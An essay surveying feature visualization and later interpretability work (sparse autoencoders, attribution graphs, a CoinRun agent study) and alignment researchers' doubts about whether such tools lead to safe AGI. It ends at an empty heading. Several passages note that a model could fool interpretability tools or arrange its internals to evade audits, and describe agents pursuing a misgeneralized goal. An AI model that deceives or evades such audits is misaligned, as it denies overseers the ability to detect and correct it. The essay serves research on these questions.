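# Why some alignment researchers doubted that visualizing image classifiers would lead to aligned AGI

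## What was visualized, and how it was supposed to help make AGI safe

Feature visualization is a technique for finding out what the parts of a neural network respond to. A neural network is a program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Training produces a long list of numbers that nobody can read like ordinary code. Interpretability, which many researchers at the time also called transparency, is the attempt to work out what those numbers do. Between 2016 and 2019, the best-known work in the area came from Chris Olah and his collaborators, first at Google Brain and then at OpenAI, and most of it concerned networks that label photographs.

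Olah hoped the work would also help align artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do most of the intellectual work that people can do. Aligning an AI system means making it try to do what its developers or users intend. Alignment researchers worry that an unaligned AGI could do enormous damage, but several of them doubted that looking inside photo-labelling networks would get anyone much closer to an aligned one.

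### How an image classifier works

An image classifier takes a picture, represented as a grid of numbers, and returns a probability for each label on a fixed list. The classifiers discussed here learned from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and chose among 1,000 labels such as "volcano" and "bell pepper".

The visualized classifiers were convolutional networks, which apply small filters across the whole picture. A filter is a small grid of weights, say three by three. At each position, the network multiplies each weight by the pixel value beneath it, adds up the products, and outputs the sum, or zero if the sum is negative. For example, a filter might have +1s in its left column, 0s in the middle and −1s in the right. The output is zero over a patch of even brightness, because the products cancel, and 3 over a patch with 1s in the left column and 0s in the right. This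 filter therefore detects vertical edges that are bright on the left, and it detects them anywhere in the picture because the network uses the same weights everywhere.

A layer holds many such filters. Each one produces a map of where in the picture it responded and how strongly, and the next layer's filters take all of these maps as input instead of the pixels. A filter in the second layer can therefore combine edges into a corner or a curve, and a filter ten layers in can respond to something as complex as a face. Researchers call a filter together with its map a channel or, more loosely, a unit or a neuron. The strength of its response is its activation.

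An image classifier learns its filters during training, which starts with random weights and repeatedly adjusts all of them to make the correct labels more probable. If a unit ends up responding to dogs' ears, no engineer designed it to do so, and researchers have to investigate the network to find out.

### Making a picture of what a unit responds to

The obvious way to find out what a unit responds to is to run many photographs through the network and keep the ones that activate it most. But Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019) point out in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* that if a photograph of a bird on a branch activates a unit, either the bird or the branch could be responsible. Feature visualization instead constructs a picture from scratch that strongly activates the unit. Dumitru Erhan, Yoshua Bengio and others introduced the idea in 2009 under the name activation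 maximization.

The procedure starts with an image of random noise. The network processes the image, and the researcher records the activation of the chosen unit. The researcher then computes the gradient, which shows how much a small increase in each pixel's value would raise or lower the activation. Each pixel's value is changed slightly in the direction that raises the activation, and the cycle repeats, often thousands of times. The arithmetic is nearly the same as in training, except that the weights stay fixed and the image changes.

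A person could work out the result for the edge filter above by hand, because the gradient is just the filter's weights. The procedure brightens the left column and darkens the right until the patch is an edge. For a unit many layers in, each pixel affects the activation along many paths, so no one could work out the result by looking at the weights, but a computer can still calculate the gradient.

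Done this plainly, it doesn't work. The image fills with fine-grained static that activates the unit very strongly and looks like nothing. Nguyen and colleagues give an example that CaffeNet, an older classifier, labels "bell pepper" and in which a person can make out no pepper at all. The static is a close relative of adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly to make a network give a wrong answer. The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty for looking unnatural:

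x* = argmax [a(x) − λR(x)]

Here x is the image, a(x) is the unit's activation, R(x) is a penalty that grows as the image gets less like a natural one, λ sets the weight of the penalty, and x* is the image that best balances high activation against a low penalty. One common choice for R is total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels and so penalizes static more than smooth areas. Each step of the search adds ε(∂a/∂x − λ∂R/∂x) to the image, where ε is a small step size. The search ends at a good image, but not necessarily the best one.

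With a weak penalty, the static comes back. With a very strong one, for instance when a second network restricts the search to realistic-looking images, the results can pass for photographs, but it is hard to tell which parts of the picture come from the network under study and which from the penalty. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, the article that made the technique widely known, took a middle course. Before every step they shifted, rescaled and rotated the image by small random amounts, so that only patterns that survive such changes could build up. They also adjusted spatial frequencies and decorrelated colours instead of raw pixels, which slows the growth of static. They ran 2,560 steps for each picture.

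### One unit of InceptionV1

They visualized InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet, a classifier that Google researchers had built in 2014. Google's announcement of the article, also titled *Feature Visualization* (2017), describes how the network's layers progress from edges to textures, then to patterns and parts of objects. Unit 143 of the layer "mixed4a", around the middle of the network, is a good example because the first picture of it is misleading.

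That picture looks like the top of a dog's head, with both eyes and with edges that curve downward, which suggests that the unit detects dog heads. Olah and colleagues then generated several pictures at once and added a term to the objective that rewards the pictures for being different from one another. The term compares the pictures' textures, which it measures by how strongly each pair of filters in a layer responds in the same places. Some of the new pictures had no eyes, and one had edges that curved upward, but they all still showed fur. The better guess was therefore that the unit responds mostly to fur texture, and photographs from the dataset broadly supported this. One of the photographs that activated the unit showed a spoon whose texture and colour were close enough to those of a dog's coat.

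A feature visualization is a source of hypotheses that somebody still has to test. Some units also couldn't be described briefly. Unit 55 of the later layer "mixed4e" responds to cats' faces, foxes' faces and the bodies of cars. Olah and colleagues took cases like this as a sign that single neurons may be the wrong way to divide up a network, but admitted they had almost no idea how to choose better units. They wrote, "By itself, feature visualization will never give a completely satisfactory understanding." They meant the technique to be one component among several.

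### The wider research programme

Google's *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) combined the pictures with attribution, which estimates how much each part of a network contributed to an answer. A researcher could then see that InceptionV1 had detected a floppy ear in a photograph and how much this had raised the probability of "Labrador retriever".

In March 2019 Shan Carter and colleagues, including Olah, published activation atlases, which map what a whole layer can represent. Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, explained the method in his Alignment Newsletter. The team took a million images, chose one random patch from each and recorded the layer's activations at that patch. They projected these activations onto a plane, with similar ones close together, and divided the plane into a grid of, for example, 50 by 50 cells. They then made a feature visualization of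 the average activation in each cell.

The team noticed in an atlas that something that looked like a baseball counted towards "great white shark", presumably because of the shark's teeth and mouth. They pasted a baseball into the corner of a photograph of a grey whale, and the network relabelled the whale as a great white shark. This is much better evidence than an attractive picture, because the team had predicted the network's behaviour from its internals and the prediction could easily have failed.

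### Olah's routes from interpretability to safety

Olah had written little about how this work would bear on AGI. The fullest account from those years is *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), which another alignment researcher, Evan Hubinger, wrote after long conversations with Olah. Olah replied underneath that it was a pretty accurate description, but that many of the ideas came from his colleagues, not all of whom would agree with him about safety.

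Olah considered auditing the most important way interpretability could help make AGI safe. Before deploying a system, its developers would use every interpretability tool they had to check what it had learned. If it had learned a dangerous stand-in for the intended goal, they could discard it and train another. Hubinger compares this to a mulligan, the free second shot that golfers sometimes allow one another. Olah didn't want the tools to depend on luck, and his team was practising on networks in which a colleague had planted a fault.

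Good enough tools might also let researchers design systems deliberately. Machine learning researchers mostly try things and keep whatever raises the score on a benchmark. If they instead built a system from parts they understood, they would have some idea of how it would fail. Olah expected, too, that partly understanding neural networks would make the remaining ignorance harder to tolerate. Similarly, he thought, people who have only seen bridges made by piling up wood may not realize what could go wrong with a bigger one, but once they have seen a proper structural analysis, they are alarmed when one is missing.

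By looking at a model's internals, developers could also give it feedback on how it reaches its answers, much as teachers ask students to show their work. In ordinary training the reward depends only on the output, so a model that gets the right answer for a bad reason is rewarded as much as one that gets it for a good reason. Olah and his co-authors had already noted in 2018 that training a model to look right when viewed through a particular tool may teach it to fool the tool.

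All three routes allow for agents, which choose actions in an environment to bring about results, whereas a classifier only labels its input. Olah also liked the idea of studying a powerful model's internals to learn about the world, without deploying the model, though he doubted that this approach could compete with agents.

He thought the work could help even if it only partly succeeded. In an interview two years later, 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, he described a best case and two fallbacks. At best, people would understand a very powerful system completely and could be confident that nothing unsafe was going on in it. If that proved too hard, they might understand one slice of it, enough to tell whether the system was being manipulative at a given moment. If that failed too, the tools might still catch some problems some of the time, which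 would give developers an occasional second chance and give society a sense of how common such problems were.

### The five premises

For work on InceptionV1 to help make AGI safe by these routes, five things have to be true, at least to some degree.

1. The methods transfer beyond image classifiers, including to agents. Olah knew this worry well. The standard reply to him, he wrote in 2019, was that models with some further property were different and his approach would fail on them. The property might be language, planning, memory of earlier inputs, sheer size or the lack of visual features. He called the concern pretty reasonable, more so for some of these than for others.
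2. The labour stays affordable as models grow. Olah compared his aim to turning a compiled program back into source code that people can follow, a goal close to what Daniel Filan had named mechanistic transparency in 2018. He accepted that the result might be as long as the entire Linux kernel, the core of an operating system, and that getting there might mean inspecting every neuron.
3. Capable models use concepts that people can grasp. A tool that displays a model's concepts perfectly is not much use if nobody can make sense of them.
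4. The tools work on a model that would mislead them. Hubinger limited his case for auditing to models that are not actively trying to deceive the tools. InceptionV1 gave no practice with the other kind.
5. What the tools show can be turned into safety. Someone has to recognize a danger in what they see, and then be able to do something about it.

The routes depend on these premises to different degrees. An audit for ordinary mistakes, such as treating a baseball as evidence of a shark, can succeed even if the tools would be useless against a deceptive model. Feedback on process is far more vulnerable to deception, because training pushes the model towards whatever satisfies the tool. Deliberate design depends most on the last premise, since spotting a fault in a finished network is easier than knowing how to build one without it.

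### Who doubted what

The doubts came from different people over about two years, mostly in posts and comments on the Alignment Forum, a website where alignment researchers discuss their work.

- 2018: Wei Dai, a cryptographer and longtime writer on AI risk, doubted that the labour would stay affordable, and guessed that the pseudocode of a human-level system would be too tangled for any team to follow. In November 2019 Dai added, in a comment under Hubinger's post, that giving a network feedback on its process amounted to "programming by nudging", which seemed a very inefficient way to program.
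- November 2018: The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the theory of alignment, doubted that people could understand systems of this type well enough at all. Nate Soares (2018), in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, expected an AGI built on principles like those of existing systems to be "too opaque to align in practice". That was a judgement on machine learning in general, and it bears on both the labour and the concepts.
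- 2019: Rohin Shah had a reservation about explanations that try to cover everything a network might do. Most possible inputs look nothing like the training data, he wrote in the Alignment Newsletter, and people will not be able to interpret what a network does with them. In November he defended the view that understanding AI better makes it safer, but he expected that view to hold up badly if AI capabilities arrived in a sudden jump.
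- November 2019: Matthew Barnett, another contributor to the forum, doubted that the tools would work on a model that would mislead them. A model that understood the tools could arrange its internals so that they passed over the part that mattered.
- Late 2019: Ben Pace, who helped run the forum, doubted the step from understanding to safety. Pace's *Useful Does Not Mean Secure* (2019) makes the case that understanding a system better helps people build useful things with it and need not make it secure.

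Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, also had doubts, but his remark that Pace quoted under Hubinger's post supports Olah's side. Christiano thought that a few failed attempts are weak evidence of how hard a problem is, because people can fail repeatedly and then solve it after ten years of effort.

Most of these people wanted the research to continue. Shah was "pretty excited" about the whale and baseball example, and thought the natural next step was to use such tools to repair a network. Barnett still expected transparency tools to help somewhat against deception. Pace, who admitted to knowing little of the technical detail, found turning a network into readable code a breathtakingly ambitious idea, and one that would be very useful if it worked. Dai had strong doubts about the whole line of research. MIRI was furthest from this approach. It was looking for new foundations for AI that would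 be transparent from the start, so that nobody would have to analyze an opaque network afterwards.

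## Would methods made for images work on language models?

In November 2019, in a comment under Hubinger's post, Olah summed up the sceptics' standard objection to the first premise as "models with X are different and your approach won't work!" X could be language, planning, large size, a lack of visual features, recurrence or reinforcement learning. A recurrent network keeps a running memory as it processes its input, for example word by word. Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding the results of its actions, without showing it the right answers. InceptionV1 had none of these properties, and an AGI would probably have most of them.

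Language models are the best test of the objection, because the most capable AI systems built since then have been language models, which learn to predict the next piece of a text. A model that reads only text also has no visual features and is usually far larger than InceptionV1, so studying one tests three values of X at once.

Olah's "approach" had several parts, though, and some might work better on text than others. One was a tool, the optimized picture. *Circuits*, a series of articles that his team began in 2020 and that the Alignment Newsletter summarized the same year, shows the rest most clearly. The team claimed that neural networks contain understandable features, such as curves or fur, and that the weights between these features form understandable circuits. In InceptionV1, for instance, a detector for dogs' heads facing either way combines a detector for dogs facing left with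 one for dogs facing right, and both of these build on detectors for fur running in a particular direction. The team also set all the weights of a curve detector by hand, and it detected curves reliably. The most speculative part of the claim was the team's suspicion that networks trained on different tasks would learn analogous features.

The articles also describe a method. The team went through all 1,056 neurons in the first five layers of InceptionV1 and sorted most of them by function.

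### The argument from track record

One reason for doubt, which Shah gave in a 2020 discussion with Filan, is that people are used to images. Shah expected networks with less familiar inputs to be a lot harder to understand. This matters for feature visualization because the technique always produces an example of whatever the network takes in. People can recognize a picture of fur at a glance, but for a network that takes protein sequences as input, the technique would produce a string of amino acids, and few people could say what was special about it.

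Olah replied to the sceptics that, as he remembered it, nobody in 2013 had expected this much progress on vision models, and many people had thought it impossible to really understand them. Critics were now pointing to other kinds of model, and he saw some risk that they were moving the goalposts. Dario Amodei, who worked with Olah at Google and OpenAI and now runs Anthropic, similarly remembers that the conventional wisdom for decades was that these models were inscrutable black boxes. Both men helped to build the field and have an interest in this version of events, though nobody who replied to Olah disputed it.

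If they remember correctly, that counts against anyone who doubts interpretability simply because neural networks are black boxes, since the same argument has already failed once. It counts much less against someone who points to a particular difference between image and language models. If familiar inputs make a network easier to understand, as Shah thought, then progress should have come first in vision, and success there is no reason to expect it elsewhere.

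Ben Pace noticed that people seemed to judge the prospects of full understanding by how their own work had gone. Olah had made a lot of progress and saw no principled reason why it should stop short of full understanding. Jessica Taylor, who had worked on alignment theory at MIRI, had made little progress and saw no principled reason to think full understanding was within reach. Olah called this a fair description of his optimism.

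The comparison is looser than it sounds. Pace was linking to Taylor's *Why I am not currently working on the AAMLS agenda* (2017), which discusses Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems, a MIRI project made up of eight theoretical problems about how to use hypothetical, highly advanced learning systems safely. The post is not about looking inside trained networks, so the lack of progress it describes is hardly evidence about Olah's methods. Taylor's explanation for that lack of progress is more useful. The team had mostly picked problems that seemed important and plausibly solvable, without a strong intuition that they could make progress, and it was often unclear what would count as a solution. Olah's team could check their work, as they had with the baseball and the whale. Progress that can be checked this way is stronger evidence, but in 2019 Olah's team had it only for images.

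Olah's history also shows that early failure means little. His first three years or so of trying to understand networks included many false starts, such as visualizing very small networks. He was excited by DeepDream, a 2015 Google program that used the same optimization to produce hallucinatory pictures, but he needed about two more years to see how it could serve as a scientific tool. He also admitted that beauty probably motivated him more than optimism did. His experience is a good reason to spend several years trying the methods on language before giving up, but not a reason to expect them to work.

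### Optimizing a sentence instead of a picture

Feature visualization works by changing the input in small steps. A pixel can change gradually from green to red, but *What does BERT dream of?* (Bäuerle and Wexler, 2020) points out that there is nothing halfway between the words "green" and "red".

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with an embedding, a list of numbers that the model learned in training. BERT, a language model that Google published in 2018, has 30,522 tokens, each with an embedding of 768 numbers. Researchers can compute the gradient for these numbers and adjust them as they would pixels, but the result may not match any token's embedding. Suppose that an embedding were a single number, with "green" at 2 and "red" at 7, and that a unit responded most strongly to 4. A search that starts at "green" would stop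 at 4, but no word has that embedding. The nearest word is still "green", which may hardly activate the unit.

Researchers can instead use the gradient to choose among real words. If a(e) is the unit's activation when the current token has the embedding e, then swapping in a token with the embedding e′ should give roughly

a(e′) ≈ a(e) + (e′ − e) · ∇a(e)

where ∇a(e) is the gradient at the current token. This estimate is accurate for tiny changes, but a swap from one word to another is rarely tiny.

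Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018) made an early attempt in *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP*, a year before Olah's comment. They used a small recurrent network trained on about 566,000 image captions. One half predicted the next word of a caption and the other half predicted visual features of the scene. When they optimized the embeddings directly, the results had an average cosine similarity of only 0.24 to the nearest real word, where 1 means pointing in the same direction and 0 means unrelated. They got better results with the Gumbel-softmax trick, which starts the search with a blend of many words and gradually forces it to settle on one.

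The search found five-word phrases that activated units more strongly than the best phrases in the captions. For one unit, the best caption phrase was "pizza a sandwich and appetizers", with an activation of 48, while the search found "fangs calzone raspberries sandwhich pizzas", with 64. The optimized phrases were nonsensical but could be informative. For a unit that predicts the word "race", the best caption phrase was about horses, while the optimized one mixed horses with motorcycles, so the unit evidently responded to both. Similarly, the extra pictures of the fur unit in InceptionV1 had corrected a first impression.

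The method mostly failed when Bäuerle and Wexler applied it to BERT, a bigger model. They started each search from one of the ten sentences in a large corpus that most activated the chosen neuron, but the search often ended with a sentence that activated it less. In one failed search, the best word for the position was "hands", but it had a very low weight in the early blend and dropped out, which left a choice among three word fragments that hardly activated the neuron. Another neuron responded strongly to "for" but only weakly to the words with the most similar embeddings, so the search had no gradient to follow toward "for". Bäuerle and Wexler wrote that their idea of feature visualization for text "was not working".

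Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*, optimized inputs without requiring them to be real words. They did this for 924 neurons in BERT's layers and compared each optimized input with the single word that activated the same neuron most. The optimized inputs produced an average activation of 42.5, while the best words produced 1.3, about 3 per cent as much. The researchers concluded that single neurons do not stand for words.

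That may well be right, but the 3 per cent is weak evidence for it. Baeumel and colleagues used no penalty for unnatural inputs, and without one the image version of the method produces only static, even for units that do respond to features such as fur. They got better evidence by optimizing an input for 250 to 450 neurons together, chosen because a particular word activated them. The results did seem to come close to real words in meaning, so BERT's representation of a word appears to be spread over hundreds of neurons.

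More recent work searches through real tokens. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, evolve a population of prompts, some optimised more for high activation and others more for fluency. Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, compared four such methods on 486 features of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. They found that the tokens the gradient ranked highest were hardly more likely than lower-ranked ones to improve a prompt, but accounted for a disproportionate share of the large improvements. Their own method builds up several prompts token by token before swapping any tokens. It beat the usual gradient-guided search on 70 per cent of the features, and human raters found its prompts easier to interpret.

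Feature visualization can work on text, but it was adapted late and with major changes, and few people use it. Cardoso and colleagues still call it underexplored for language models. The standard method is to run a large body of text through the model and keep the passages that activate a unit most, which is the approach feature visualization was meant to improve on. This method has the same weakness with text as with images. As with the bird on the branch, a set of passages may not show whether a unit responds to their topic or to the language they are all written in. Baeumel and colleagues recount a 2021 study by Bolukbasi and others in which BERT neurons seemed to encode a clear concept in one collection of texts and an unrelated one in another.

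Sceptics who expected image visualization methods to fail on language models were therefore largely right. The obstacle was that text comes in separate words. Shah's reason doesn't explain the failure, since people are at least as used to reading text as to looking at pictures.

### Better units than neurons

Olah's team had already suspected that single neurons were the wrong way to divide up a network, and the problem is worse in language models, whose neurons typically respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons and so can't give each concept its own neuron. According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), attention heads and layers are no better as units. Attention heads, which move information between words, also respond to a mixture of things,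 and some representations may stretch across several layers.

Researchers responded by training a second network to find better units. This network, a sparse autoencoder, takes the activations x from one place in the language model, at one token, and computes

f = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂f + b₂

where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The list f is much longer than x, with about 16,000 entries in the autoencoders that Cardoso and colleagues used, and x̂ is an attempt to rebuild x from f. In a common version, training adjusts the weights W₁ and W₂ and the offsets b₁ and b₂ to make this quantity small:

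‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The squared difference penalizes a poor reconstruction. The sum penalizes activity, so only a few entries of f are above zero for any one token, and λ sets the strength of this penalty. Each entry is a feature, corresponding to a particular mixture of the original neurons. Since only a few features can be active at once, each tends to have a single recognizable meaning. In Gemma 2 2B, for example, one feature responds to text about the Marvel films and another to words like "bit" and "little".

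To label a feature, researchers usually read the passages that activate it most. In Anthropic's papers, "feature visualization" now means a display of these passages, though the term originally referred to pictures.

### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Besides features that people can label, Olah's team had claimed that the connections between features form circuits that people can follow. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) developed attribution graphs, a way to trace such connections, on an 18-layer language model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) then applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, the lightweight commercial model Anthropic had released in October 2024. Olah is an author of both papers.

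The method starts with a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. An autoencoder reconstructs the activations it receives, whereas the transcoder learns to replace the model's neurons with 30 million features. For each prompt, the researchers add a correction for whatever the features fail to reproduce, and they copy the pattern of attention between words from the original model without explaining it. They then calculate how strongly each active feature influences later features and the output, discard the minor influences, and group features with related meanings by hand.

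The paper's introductory example is an unfinished sentence that calls for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly supplies "Austin". The model might have reached this answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital, or it might have memorized a similar sentence. The graph showed both routes. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and these combined with features for capitals to promote "Austin". Dallas also had a direct connection to Austin.

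This kind of graph describes the transcoder's imitation of the model, so the team tested it by intervening in the model itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features that promote naming a capital, the model gave an answer that was not a capital. They then ran the same prompt with Oakland instead of Dallas to find the features that stood for California. Back on the Dallas prompt, they suppressed the Texas features and switched on the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento".

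This is the same kind of evidence as the baseball and the whale. The team labelled and grouped the features before measuring their effects, and the model could easily have given a different answer. So for this prompt, a language model contains understandable features connected in an understandable circuit. Anyone who believed in 2019 that nothing like this would exist outside vision was wrong. The experiment does not test whether different networks learn analogous features.

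It is much less clear how often the claim holds. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that they got satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published are successes, and even in those they believe they captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. For the other three quarters, the features may be there and the method may miss them, or much of the computation may not divide into understandable parts at all. The estimate is consistent with both explanations, so optimists and sceptics can both accept it.

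It also comes from a model that was lightweight even in 2024, and the 2026 text-visualization experiments used a much smaller one. Of the values of X that language models can test, great size has the least evidence. The methods are also still changing. Lindsey and colleagues don't think cross-layer transcoders are the best long-term way to divide up a model, and Google DeepMind's interpretability team cut back its work on sparse autoencoders in 2025.

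### From every neuron to one prompt at a time

Researchers still follow the same broad steps with language models. Sharkey and colleagues describe reverse engineering as breaking a network into parts, forming a hypothesis about what each part does, and testing the hypothesis. Olah's team did all of this with InceptionV1. Breaking up that network took little effort because they mostly used its individual neurons as the parts. Finding the parts of a language model now takes a lot of computation. People still do much of the remaining work by eye. Lindsey and colleagues count their interactive display for exploring graphs among their most important contributions, and they report that a practiced user can sometimes spot the key mechanisms in under ten minutes.

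The ambition to look at everything did not carry over to language models. In a 2020 review of Hubinger's post, Filan noted that Olah's team had inspected all the neurons and weights by hand and did not expect this to scale. Nobody reads through 30 million features, and researchers instead pick a prompt, trace one answer, and label the features that turn up along the way. This produces a growing collection of explained answers rather than the catalogue of the network's parts that the work on InceptionV1 was heading towards.

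The difference matters for auditing. With a complete catalogue, an auditor could at least hope to notice a part that should not be there. With explanations of single answers, an auditor can find a problem only on the prompts that somebody chose to examine, and only if the method works on them. Olah had wanted audits that did not depend on luck. In 2025 he and his co-authors wrote that their method might "get lucky" and catch some problems, but that there was a very significant likelihood that it would miss the computation that mattered for safety.

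## Would methods made for classifiers work on agents that plan?

The sceptics also included reinforcement learning and planning among the values of X in their objection, and explaining how a language model finishes one sentence does little to test those cases. An agent's actions affect what it observes next, whereas an image classifier's output has no effect on the next picture it receives. The agent therefore benefits from remembering what has happened and from planning, which means choosing an action by working out where it and later actions would lead. Training may also give an agent something like a goal, an outcome that it keeps bringing about when circumstances change.

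When a commenter under Hubinger's post asked whether agents trained by reinforcement learning were generally more dangerous than other models, Olah agreed that they have "a much wider range of accident concerns". Another commenter, Steven Byrnes, argued that a system can't manipulate or deceive anyone unless it models the consequences of its own outputs, which an agent has to do. Even a robot vacuum has to predict what its motors will do. Agents therefore most needed auditing, but they were also the systems least like InceptionV1.

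### Filan's Tetris argument

Daniel Filan doubted that agents would be harder to understand, at least in the part that chooses actions. In 2018 Filan observed that people find it hard to describe how they recognize a laptop, but much easier to describe how they play Tetris, or even Go, if they can take recognizing objects for granted. Filan therefore expected good tools to explain a Tetris-playing network's strategy in terms of parts like "locate the T-shaped piece", and researchers to need neuron visualization only for those parts.

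In Tetris, pieces made of four squares fall into a well, the player turns and shifts them, and every completed row disappears. Suppose that a network already has detectors for the falling piece, for completed rows and for holes, which are empty squares with something on top of them. Its strategy could then be very short. For each place where the piece could land, it computes

score = 10 × completed rows − 5 × holes − height of the stack

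and it picks the landing with the highest score. A landing that completes a row but leaves one hole and a stack six squares high scores 10 − 5 − 6 = −1. A landing that completes nothing and leaves no holes and a stack seven high scores −7, so the network completes the row.

The same example shows why a catalogue of what a network detects may not reveal its goal. If someone reverses the three signs in the formula, the network will act to fill the well as fast as possible. This changes only three numbers that come after the detectors, so feature visualization would produce the same picture of each detector as before.

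Filan's argument assumes that the network has learned a procedure of this kind, but it might instead have learned thousands of rules of thumb, each linking a pattern on the screen to a button. Filan also expected exceptions. Filan thought that people who avoid oversight often do so because it irritates them, without any calculation, and that irritation is hard to explain by introspection. Something in a network could similarly steer its behaviour and be hard to break down into simpler steps, although the analysis would at least show where it was and how the network used it.

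Shah disagreed in their 2020 discussion, and expected particular difficulty with systems that were better than people at their task. Filan replied that planning was far more likely than image recognition to involve crisp algorithms that people could express mathematically. Filan also thought that intelligence has a fairly simple mathematical core, though not every intelligent system has to have it. Filan admitted that this view might be a bias picked up in the lab of Marcus Hutter, who works on mathematical theories of intelligence.

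### An agent that plays CoinRun

In *Understanding RL Vision* (2020), Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, with guidance from Olah, applied the methods to an agent that plays CoinRun. In this platform game, a character jumps over buzzsaws and enemies and earns its only reward by reaching a coin at the end of the level. The game generates each level at random. The agent is a convolutional network that takes a single 64-by-64-pixel image and returns a probability for each of nine actions, along with a value, roughly its estimate of the chance of reaching the coin. After about two billion steps of training, it failed about one level in 200.

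The team had made this agent easier to study than most. They gave it no memory, so they could examine one image at a time, and they used five convolutional layers instead of twelve.

Even so, feature visualization failed beyond the first layer, where it produced only "featureless clouds of color". More jitter, penalties on extreme colours, different objectives and more varied artwork in the game did not help. The team believes that CoinRun requires so little visual skill that a network can identify objects from a few pixels. Such shortcuts work on real screens from the game but behave unpredictably on the strange images produced during optimization.

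Patches of real game screens worked better. For combinations of channels in the third convolutional layer, the patches with the strongest activations showed recognizable things, such as coins, buzzsaws or enemies moving left. To measure how much each detector mattered, the team used integrated gradients, a form of attribution. If a is the list of activations in the layer and F(a) is the value that the rest of the network computes from them, then activation aᵢ gets the credit

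cᵢ = aᵢ ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂aᵢ)(ta) dt

This amounts to increasing all the activations together, from zero to their actual strength, and recording how much each contributes to the change in value. The credits add up to the total change, F(a) − F(0). Coins usually received positive credit and enemies negative.

The team could now explain individual mistakes. At one point the agent's estimated value jumped from 95 to 98 per cent for a single step because a curved yellow-brown shape in the background resembled a coin. In one failed level, an enemy passed in front of a buzzsaw, and the agent, which had no memory, moved as if the buzzsaw were no longer there.

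They also tested their labels by editing the network. If v is the combination of channels that detects buzzsaws, multiplying the next layer's input by I − vvᵀ/‖v‖² removes its component along v. Over 10,000 levels, this edit raised failures caused by buzzsaws from 0.37 to 12.76 per cent of levels and left other failures almost unchanged, so the detector was labelled correctly. But when the team made buzzsaws invisible to the unedited agent, buzzsaws caused failures in 32.20 per cent of levels. The network must have had other ways of detecting buzzsaws that the analysis had missed.

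Only the third layer was easy to read. Later layers, which help turn objects into decisions, seemed to respond to mixtures of objects that the team found hard to decipher. This counts against Filan's prediction, because the team had already named the objects and the strategy still didn't become clear. Hilton and colleagues suspect that the game is the cause, because CoinRun rearranges its objects in every level but keeps the same few rules. They proposed a "diversity hypothesis", that features at a given level of abstraction tend to be understandable if and only if the training was varied enough at that level. An agent can memorize a few game levels, but to do well on many it has to learn features that work in general.

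To test this, they trained networks on different numbers of levels, and two researchers judged how many of each network's main features made sense. The table shows the average across two networks for each number of levels.

| Training levels | New levels completed | Features judged understandable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

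If the hypothesis holds elsewhere, agents with broader training should be easier to understand, which is the opposite of what Shah expected. But the evidence is thin, and Hilton and colleagues themselves call the hypothesis "highly unproven". For one of the networks trained on 100 levels, one researcher judged 52.5 per cent of the features understandable and the other judged 8.75 per cent. Both could partly guess how many levels a network had trained on, and they stopped scoring once the trend looked clear.

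### The coin and the wall

This analysis did not establish that the agent was trying to reach the coin, although the agent had a coin detector whose activity raised its estimate of success. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so an agent heading for the coin would have behaved the same as one heading for the end.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, moved the coin to random places. Agents trained on the ordinary game still dodged the enemies skilfully, but they often ran past the coin to the end of the level. When the researchers tested the network that Hilton's team had published, it did the same. The coin had some influence, since the agents missed it slightly less often than they would have if they had ignored it. *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023) reports a similarly small difference,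 with an ordinary agent collecting the moved coin in 59.13 per cent of levels and a baseline agent in 55.50 per cent. That gap may only mean that the ordinary agent was better at staying alive.

The catalogue of what the network detected was accurate, but it was misleading about what the agent was pursuing. One reason is that the network outputs the value and the actions separately, so a coin can raise the value without attracting the agent. Hilton and colleagues had already noticed another reason when a few attributions had an unexpected sign. Coins and long walls both appear at the end of every level. If the value should rise by 2 points when the end comes into view, the network can add 1 for the coin and 1 for the wall, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. Training doesn't favour either, because the total is the same. The value attributed to a coin on ordinary levels is therefore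 a poor guide to what will happen when the coin and the wall are in different places.

The tools were more informative once the coin had moved. Langosco's team tracked the agent's value estimate through one run and found that it rose far more when the far wall came into view than when the coin did. Looking inside the network helped explain the problem, but only after a change to the game had exposed it. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, reproduced the failure and then remedied it by changing the training. An agent trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find coins anywhere.

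### Look-ahead in a chess network

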